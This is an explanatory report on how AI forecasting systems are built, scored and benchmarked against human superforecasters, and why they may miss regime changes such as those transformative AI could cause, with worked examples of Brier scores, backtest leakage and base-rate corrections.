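# AI forecasting systems under regime change and unprecedented conditions

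## What AI forecasters do and what counts as a regime change

An AI forecaster is a computer system that outputs probabilities or predicted values for future events, such as the chance that a candidate wins an election or the price of electricity tomorrow afternoon. These systems learn from past data. On many test questions they now do about as well as the best human forecasters, and in weather forecasting they rival the best physical models. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates events, so that patterns fitted to earlier data no longer hold. Advanced AI could itself cause regime changes in employment, research, energy use and many other areas, and governments and companies may well use AI forecasters to predict them. Researchers can partly test whether the forecasters would miss such changes, and whether they would miss them in a consistent way.

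### Two kinds of forecaster

Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to numerical data, while judgmental forecasting arrives at a probability by weighing news, reports and experience. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. The company can make a statistical estimate from the prices of similar properties, but then a news article reports that a nearby building has begun to tilt. This news clearly lowers the property's expected value, but it is hard to express as a column in a table.

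AI forecasters come in the same two kinds. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of the statistical kind, an Amazon model with 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The model takes one or more time series (measurements in time order) of up to 8,192 steps each. Users can add related series whose future values they already know, such as public holidays. It rescales each series using statistics of its past values, cuts it into short patches and passes them through the network, which forecasts up to 1,024 future steps at once. It needs no retraining for a new series because it infers the pattern from the history in the input.

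The output is a set of values, each at a different probability level. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) uses 21 levels, from 1% to 99%. If the value at the 5% level is €40 and the value at the 95% level is €90, the model gives a 90% probability that the price will fall between the two.

Ansari and colleagues trained the model on real records and on synthetic series, which they generated by combining random trends, cycles and delayed links between variables. Synthetic data can contain patterns that appear in no real record, which might help under regime change. But the model uses only the numbers in its input, so a law that parliament passed yesterday doesn't affect the forecast until someone encodes it as another series.

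Judgmental AI forecasters put a language model inside a scaffold, a program that makes the model search, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. The model needs to search because its training data ends at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built an early system of this type, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). A language model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for each. For an election, the sub-questions might cover campaign money, the economy and foreign affairs. A model then rates the retrieved articles for relevance, drops the low-rated ones and summarises the rest. Language models write out their reasoning and a probability several times, and the program averages the probabilities after trimming the extremes.

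Alur and colleagues gave the model more control over the search. Their system uses several agents, each a language model that chooses its own next step. The agents research the question separately, choosing each query based on earlier results. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. Its forecast replaces the average of the agents' forecasts only when it reports high confidence. A statistical adjustment then produces the final number.

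These systems can forecast questions for which no useful series of numbers exists. One example, from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that news can also change a forecast before its effects reach any data series, but adds that this flexibility does not by itself demonstrate better accuracy. Halawi and colleagues say that judgmental forecasting stays accurate when distribution shift (any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use) is large. The evidence they cite is about people, so it does not settle how language models behave.

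### One question from start to finish

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the "Gulf of America". The forecasting site Metaculus later asked whether WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) traces five independent runs of one system on this question. After each search, the language model rewrites a short summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Those questions shape the next search.

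All five runs started at 0.5. In one run, after the first search, the model noted that fewer than 1% of renaming attempts succeed and lowered its probability to 0.05. In the next step it found the executive order and a changed label on Google Maps, and raised the probability to 0.65. The next seven steps did not change the forecast. On submission, the model lowered it to 0.28 because of earlier signs that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone must edit by hand. The model missed this point in the other four runs. The five forecasts averaged 0.57, and the answer was No.

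Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, so an event with a true chance of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. They correct for this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, about 1.73, which pushes every probability away from one half. The correction improved their scores over hundreds of questions, but it would have made the forecast of 0.57 slightly worse by raising it to 0.62. It would also lower a forecast of 5% to 0.6%, which could matter a good deal under regime change. That fixes an error if the 5% came from hedging, but if it reflected a real chance of a break with the past, the corrected forecast leaves out most of that chance.

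The early fall to 0.05 came from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The forecaster chooses these cases, called the reference class, and a different choice can completely change the forecast. Few attempts to rename a place succeed, but renamings ordered by a US president are a different and much smaller class. Here the broader class gave the better forecast.

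Apple's share price shows how a base rate depends on which days are counted. In mid-May 2026 the shares traded above $300 on four days and closed above it on one of them. The base rate of a close above $300 was therefore 25% among days when the price crossed $300, but close to zero among all days in the company's history, because the price had never been that high before.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shares to show how a scaffold can make its starting point explicit. The question was whether Apple would close above $300 on May 19. The system took the overnight price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%, assumed no upward or downward drift, and calculated a starting probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308 to 1. It then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, by 0.78 for the repeated failures to hold above $300,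 and by 1.12 for good earnings and a share buyback. This gave odds of 0.229 to 1, or a probability of 0.19. Apple did not close above $300.

The starting probability is based on ordinary conditions continuing, so the system can account for a break only through the multipliers. This is sensible for a stock over one day. For a question about the economy in 2035, the forecast would depend almost entirely on whether the list of multipliers includes the right one and how large the system makes it.

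### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 30% to each of 200 events, about 60 should happen. If 90 happen, the events it rated at 30% occurred 45% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while still calibrated. If the climate shifts and it rains on 45% of days, the same daily forecast of 30% is no longer calibrated.

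The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. On the Apple question, Cao and colleagues compared their system with three other agents, which gave 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43. The outcome was No, so those forecasts score 0.56, 0.20 and 0.18, while their system's 0.19 scores 0.04. A single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If Apple had closed at $301, the 0.75 forecast would have scored 0.06 and the 0.19 forecast would have scored 0.66.

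The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster does best on it, in expectation, by stating its true beliefs. To see why, let t be the true chance of the event and p the forecast. The expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest at p = t. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25. Using the absolute gap instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because a forecast of 0.7 would then have an expected score of 0.42 and a forecast of 1.0 only 0.30.

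If an event has a true chance of 5%, a forecaster that states 0.6% gets a Brier score only about 0.002 worse on average than one that states 5%. A system can therefore rank high on a Brier leaderboard while giving almost no weight to rare breaks with the past.

For numerical outcomes the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It asks a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold x, namely whether the outcome will be x or less, and adds up the Brier scores:

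CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. If a forecast gives equal chances to 10°C and 14°C, F(x) is 0.5 between those two values, so every threshold there contributes 0.25. If the temperature turns out to be 12°C, the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1 degree. If it turns out to be 20°C, the thresholds between 14 and 20 each contribute a full 1, because the forecast gave no chance to anything above 14°C, and the score is 1 + 6 = 7 degrees. Once an outcome is outside the range a forecast allows, each further degree adds one degree to the score.

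### What can change

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) separates failures caused by a passing event from those caused by a regime change. Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, was a passing event. Demand for heating reached a record while power plants froze and sensors failed, and millions of people lost power for days. The COVID-19 lockdowns changed how people used electricity for much longer, and previously well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their usual size. How long a change must last to count as a regime change depends on the forecast. A lockdown of several months is a new regime for a model that predicts tomorrow's demand, but a brief episode for someone planning power stations over thirty years.

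Regime changes can be classified by which part of the process has changed. Let x be what the forecaster observes and y the outcome. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) formally defines three of the four cases that matter here.

The inputs can change while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that predicts customer behaviour from social and economic data as its mix of customers gradually changes. If older customers always preferred home delivery and there are now more of them, the old rule still works. But the model can still predict badly if its training data included very few older customers. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes this problem in hospitals, where a new screening procedure makes once-rare measurements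 common and the model was trained on too few examples to use them.

The frequency of an outcome can change while its signs stay the same. In a pandemic, the disease causes the same cough as before, but more people have it, so a cough is more likely to be a sign of the disease. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses an example of this kind. Doctors who know the new frequency can correct for the change with simple arithmetic. If they keep using last year's frequency, they will consistently underestimate the chance of disease and miss cases.

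The relation between inputs and outcomes can itself change. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia. After 2020, the same patches might mean COVID-19 pneumonia. Adjusting for how common each disease is can't fully correct a rule that links the image to the wrong disease. The forecaster needs new examples or an explanation of what has changed.

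Finally, the event may never have occurred in the record from which the forecaster learned. If a town has sixty years of river measurements and no flood over its wall, the observed frequency is zero, but that does not mean the chance is zero. An unprecedented event can happen without a regime change, because even an unchanged river will eventually overtop the wall. A regime change may also consist entirely of familiar events that have become more common. Transformative AI could involve a regime change and unprecedented events at once, which is one reason forecasts about it are hard to judge.

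### The claim about transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the effects of AI systems but not what they can do in a laboratory. It also compares AI with only one past case, which provides very little basis for estimating a base rate.

Ordinary forecasts can also depend on whether a regime change occurs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a test in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its explanation cited fifty years of failed vaccine efforts and described the goal as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast that mostly describes the world without transformative AI will be too low if there is a fair chance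 that such AI arrives in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of success is 5% without transformative AI and 50% with it, and that the chance it arrives in time is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. The system may already have made some allowance for this. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5 to 10%. The agreement suggests that people and machines reason alike here, but it doesn't prove that they are right.

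The claim to test is that AI forecasters err in a predictable direction, and by more than their stated uncertainty implies, on questions where AI changes the process that generates the outcome.

The expected error is to predict that the pattern in the record will continue. A forecaster would underestimate change when the record shows little of it, and would expect fast growth to last longer than it does. Researchers can check this by wording each question so that Yes means a break with the earlier pattern, then seeing whether Yes comes up more often than the forecasts imply.

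The size of an error also has to be judged against the forecast's stated uncertainty. If 100 independent events each have a 10% probability, about 10 should happen, with a standard deviation of 3. Chance could easily produce 13 but would be unlikely to produce 20. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent check is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* that when traffic switched between free-flowing and congested, ranges that should have contained 90% of observed speeds contained as few as 55%. The errors exceeded the stated uncertainty even though traffic jams are common in the historical record. This finding does not show that the errors have a predictable direction, or that AI-driven change would have the same effect.

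The claim could look true when it is false for two reasons. First, questions about AI are not independent. One leap in capability can resolve dozens of them to Yes, so 20 breaks out of 100 may amount to a single surprise. Second, the choice of questions can decide the result. Anyone who sees the outcomes before picking out the cases where AI changed everything will pick the surprises, so the questions have to be sorted before the outcomes are known.

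Several findings would count against the claim. The forecasts might be too high as often as they are too low. The errors might be large but stay within ranges that the forecaster had widened to allow for them. AI forecasters might make the same errors on questions unaffected by AI, which would point to a general fault rather than one tied to AI-driven change. Or systems with access to news might adjust within weeks of the first reports. The claim would then hold only for forecasts made before the change became visible, which would still matter for long-range planning but much less for decisions that people can revise every month.

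## How accurate AI forecasters are and which questions the tests ask

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few weeks or months. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench and FutureEval, two ongoing tests that collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Their main scores are averages over many questions, so a forecaster can score well while missing nearly every break from past patterns.

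### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, which poses 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms where people bet on future events or post probabilities for them. For market questions, forecasters see the platform's probability, known as the market price, from ten days before their forecasts are due.

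ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 50, and one that is always certain and right scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports autumn scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. This score is closer to 50 than to 100, although some of the gap to 100 is unavoidable because many events are uncertain.

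The claim of parity between AI systems and superforecasters depends on a statistical test. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results proves equality, because a system with a p-value of 0.14 may well be somewhat worse than superforecasters, with too few resolved questions to show it. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

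AI systems reached parity on dataset questions first, in May 2026. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which the institute says no AI model had done before.

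AI forecasters have improved quickly. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports a Brier score of 0.117 for the best language model of October 2024 and 0.102 for an xAI model from a year later, which was still 0.017 behind superforecasters. The paper extended the trend to predict parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity came about four months before the central estimate.

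### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

In FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions during the same months. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Ten experienced human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of these questions, and the site hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions and compared their combined forecast with that of the Pros.

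The head-to-head score is zero when both teams do equally well and negative when the Pros do better. On yes-or-no questions, it is 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. The scores below come from Metaculus up to spring 2026 and from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, for the latest season.

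| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros for four seasons and then closed almost the whole gap in summer. Two equally good teams would differ by at least as much as the summer teams did about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots, but it is shrinking. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The bot team's summer result also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

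The confidence interval also narrowed, from about 17 points wide in Q2 2025 to about 7 in spring 2026, although the number of questions barely changed (93 and 99). The two teams' scores on each question had therefore moved much closer together. The mix of questions may explain part of this, but the change suggests that the bots and the Pros now make similar forecasts. If so, they will tend to miss the same breaks, and comparing their scores will not reveal those misses.

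In spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (+3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). There were only 21 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, so these differences could easily be noise.

Metaculus also enters its own bots, with a prompt that instructs them to lean towards whatever would happen if nothing changed, because change is usually slow. This is sound advice for most tournament questions, but if one of these bots underestimates change, the cause may be the prompt rather than anything the model learned from past data. Running the same bots without that instruction would separate the two. None of the Metaculus bots reached the top ten in spring 2026, and the best entries may use quite different prompts.

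The Metaculus Cup is a smaller contest in which people and AI systems compete directly each season. According to Astral Codex Ten, it has about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Cup for the first time. The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

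De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares these results to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI systems equal human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and changed position mainly because of the systems' speed. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical base rates. This is a large advantage while those rates hold, but in a regime change the same work could produce a precise estimate of a frequency that no longer applies.

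### The dispute over the human baseline

The strongest criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024, while AI systems keep improving. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute confirming that newer models and superforecasters have answered no questions in common. If the recent questions are easier, the AI systems will look better than they are.

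The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it takes the market price on the day the forecasts were due and subtracts that price's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market scored 0.10 and a forecaster scored 0.08, the adjusted score is −0.02, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the institute tested this method on simulated data with a known true ranking. The adjusted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

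Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually hard or easy mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the separate sets of questions do not seem to distort the human score much, at least on market questions. But the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, all from one round, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

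Good Judgment also objects that in 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. No statistical adjustment can correct for this. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The AI systems have thus matched the median of individual superforecasters, but a team might still be ahead.

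Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, taken before the July result, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Some superforecasters added that an early AI win would mean little, because the benchmark has many data-heavy questions and developers submit so many systems that one would eventually come out ahead by chance.

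FutureEval avoids the main problems because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, and the human forecasts are new each season. In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite it as evidence that people led AI by a large margin. The spring and summer results, which Metaculus published later, showed that most of that lead was gone. Hatch's remaining reply is that Metaculus Pros are not certified superforecasters and do not follow Good Judgment's team-based process. This is true, but the claim that people forecast better then depends on a comparison that nobody has run. Good Judgment has invited AI companies to a direct contest and says none has accepted.

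Hatch expects AI to do very well where data is plentiful and conditions are fairly stable, and less well in geopolitics, policy and emerging technology, where data is sparse. This is close to the claim that AI forecasters miss regime changes. Hatch also writes that nobody has tested AI against people on these hard cases and that anyone declaring a winner is guessing. A prediction that people would win is therefore also a guess.

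The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 and to add quantile questions, in which forecasters give values at several probability levels instead of a single probability. These would show whether a forecaster's ranges are wide enough to include surprises. Neither the new forecasts nor the quantile questions seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and on November 19 *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July result.

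### How much forecasters add to the market price

Since ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, a system could do well on market questions by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus therefore used 423,396 resolved forecasts to compare 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few among hundreds of forecasters will beat the market by luck.

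Two came close. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 Brier points (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median beat it by 0.017 (uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, since the institute chose them as its benchmark in 2024, before it had any results. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already ranked high on many of the same questions.

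The institute's own test models forecast much better when they are given the market price. Their score on the market index rises to 68.1 from 51.5, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so these models used the price but made it slightly worse. Systems with better search and scaffolding may depend on it less, but Cassi's system still compares its forecast with the market price and lets a language model revise the forecast if the two differ significantly. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version of the system by nearly 0.01 Brier points, or about two thirds of a year's progress at the rate they measured.

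A test by the Financial Times, which Good Judgment describes, found the same pattern on US interest rate decisions. The AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it at a little over 90%, while the AI system fell below 90% before converging. The central bank did cut rates, but this is a single case, and a forecast of 100% would have scored very badly if it had not.

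Human forecasters can sometimes beat a betting market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US Senate races as they stood the day before the election. Superforecasters had a better Brier score than the betting site Polymarket, 0.086 to 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was not complete. A Republican win there would widen the gap. Senate races tend to swing together, so these are far fewer than 16 independent tests. The comparison included no AI system.

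An AI forecaster that relies on market prices will share the market's errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million questions on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that copied these crowds would look well calibrated overall but be biased in the same areas.

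### What the averages hide

The results depend on which questions the tests ask. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a table in which Karger and colleagues sorted 6,402 early ForecastBench questions by topic and source. About half came from one database of armed conflict and asked about increases in violence in particular places. Only 4% concerned science and technology. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions, because a forecaster can answer them from existing climate data.

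The headline scores cover few conditional questions, such as how unemployment will change if companies automate most office work. Many questions about transformative AI are conditional, because they ask what will follow if a certain capability arrives. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had no current measurement. They also disagreed about whether forecasts of AI progress have a special problem.

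Even if a test includes breaks with the past, they have little effect on the average score. Suppose that a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and that 10 of them turn out to be breaks, where the answer is Yes. A forecaster that says 1% every time gets a Brier score of

(10 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01²) / 1,000 = 0.0099

A much better forecaster gives 50% to five of the breaks and 1% to everything else, so it raises no false alarms. It scores

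(5 × 0.5² + 5 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0062

Advance warning of half of all breaks would be very valuable to a government, but it would improve the score by only about 0.004. Ordinary model progress improved ForecastBench scores by about 0.015 in a year, so a developer could gain as much by waiting three months for a better model.

The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalizes confident errors more heavily. Even so, the forecaster in the same example that catches half the breaks gains only about 2 points per question, which is less than the uncertainty in the spring 2026 head-to-head score (3.6 points in either direction). At a rate of 10 breaks per 1,000 questions, the 99 questions that the bots and Pros both answered would contain about one break.

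Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every coin toss has an average Brier score of 0.125. One that uses only the base rate for rare events but does moderately better on the coin tosses gets a better score of about 0.10. A developer who tunes a system to the average Brier score will therefore work mainly on questions with near-even odds.

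Adjusting scores for question difficulty can hide breaks. If the market and an AI forecaster both give an event 3% and it happens, each has a Brier score of 0.94. The adjusted score is the difference between them, which is zero, the same as if both had been right. This adjustment is reasonable for comparing forecasters on different questions, but it makes an error shared by the AI system and the market look like a hard question. Comparing bots with Pros has the same limitation, because the head-to-head score does not change when both teams miss the same event.

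Leaderboards can also reward forecasters that ignore the chance of a sudden break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leap in AI has a 10% chance of happening this year, and that 100 questions will all resolve to Yes if it happens and to No if it doesn't. A calibrated forecaster gives each question 10%, and an overconfident one gives each 0%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0 if there is no leap, and 0.81 and 1 if there is. The calibrated forecaster does better on average (0.09 against 0.10), but the overconfident one ranks higher 90% of the time. Paleka and colleagues warn of this effect wherever many questions depend on one underlying event. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, but for transformative AI there may be no earlier period with a comparable leap.

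### Why tests on past breaks are unreliable

Researchers could find many more breaks by looking at past events. For example, they could give an AI forecaster only information from before February 2020 and ask how many people would be working from home that April. Such a test, called a backtest, gives an answer without months of waiting. It works only if the forecaster doesn't know what happened next, which is hard to ensure.

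When a test asks about past events, the outcomes may be in the model's training data. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, but they do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. The model replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a good guess, since the press had already discussed a November visit in October. There is no such doubt about the pandemic, because the training data of any model trained on recent text contains many accounts of it.

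Search results can leak the outcome too. Search engines let users exclude pages after a certain date, but website owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments show recent news. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events, even when every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. These results would give a forecaster a hint that nobody had at the time.

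The choice of questions can reveal answers as well. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher uses this question in a 2025 backtest because its answer is already known, the answer must be No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the test set of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another set. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such set, simple classifiers could answer over 80% correctly.

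These leaks are probably worst for the breaks that matter most here, because people write far more about a pandemic or a financial crash than about an ordinary month. They mostly help the forecaster, and a model that predicts a past break may have remembered it. Missing a break in a backtest is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than predicting one is of skill.

Researchers can reduce the risk that a test gives away its answers by using only events from after the model's release, searching a fixed archive of old pages with an older search program, and including only questions for which they could already have confirmed either answer. But using only events from after the release excludes all earlier breaks. If a model came out six months ago, researchers can test it on only six months of events, and few of those will be breaks. For a current model, the cleanest method is to record its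 forecasts now and wait, but by the time enough breaks have occurred to judge it, developers will probably have replaced it several times.

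## Why calibration fails when conditions shift and how forecasters adapt

A daily rain forecast of 30% loses its calibration when the climate shifts, and any forecaster that keeps using its old rule after conditions change can become miscalibrated in the same way. The size of the error and how fast the forecaster can correct it depend on what has changed.

### A changed base rate

Suppose a warning sign in company accounts appears in 50% of firms that will go bankrupt within a year and in 5% of firms that won't. The sign is ten times as common among failing firms, so its likelihood ratio is 10, and a forecaster should multiply the odds of bankruptcy by 10 when it appears. If 2% of all firms fail each year, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204 to 1. The sign raises them to 0.204 to 1, which is a probability of 17%. In a recession that lifts the failure rate to 20%, the starting odds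 are 0.25 to 1 and the sign raises them to 2.5 to 1, or 71%. A forecaster trained when the failure rate was 2% still gives 17%. Its likelihood ratio is still correct, but its starting odds are out of date, so firms with the sign fail about four times as often as it predicts.

The correction is simple if the forecaster knows both the old base rate π₀ and the new one π₁:

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

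In the example, the factor is 0.25/0.0204, or 12.25, which turns odds of 0.204 into 2.5. The formula works only if the evidence looks the same as before, both among cases where the event happens and among cases where it doesn't. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) uses this condition to define this kind of shift.

A forecaster can also carry a wrong base rate from its tests into real use. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) examined Jev, a fast decision model, on the Nasdaq-100 share index. Large declines occurred 4% of the time, but Jev gave them a probability of 16–24%, probably because its benchmark questions had balanced answers. Correcting this error made Jev about as accurate as a forecaster that always states the base rate, so the correction added no skill. The 88 test weeks contained only one episode of large decline, too few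 to show whether Jev could predict one. Jev overestimated the chance of a rare event, whereas people expect the opposite error under transformative AI. The direction of the error depends on whether the forecaster's base rate is above or below the true one.

The hard part is estimating π₁, the new base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content filter facing a new wave of abuse that raises the share of unsafe posts from 20% to 35%. Its operators can estimate the new share by having people check 50–200 posts. With 50 posts, the standard error is almost 7 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 25% or 45%. A large website can check more posts the same day, but a bankruptcy forecaster has to wait for firms to fail. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 50 firms contains one failure on average. On the first day of the recession there are no outcomes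 yet, so the forecaster has only the old base rate when it is most misleading.

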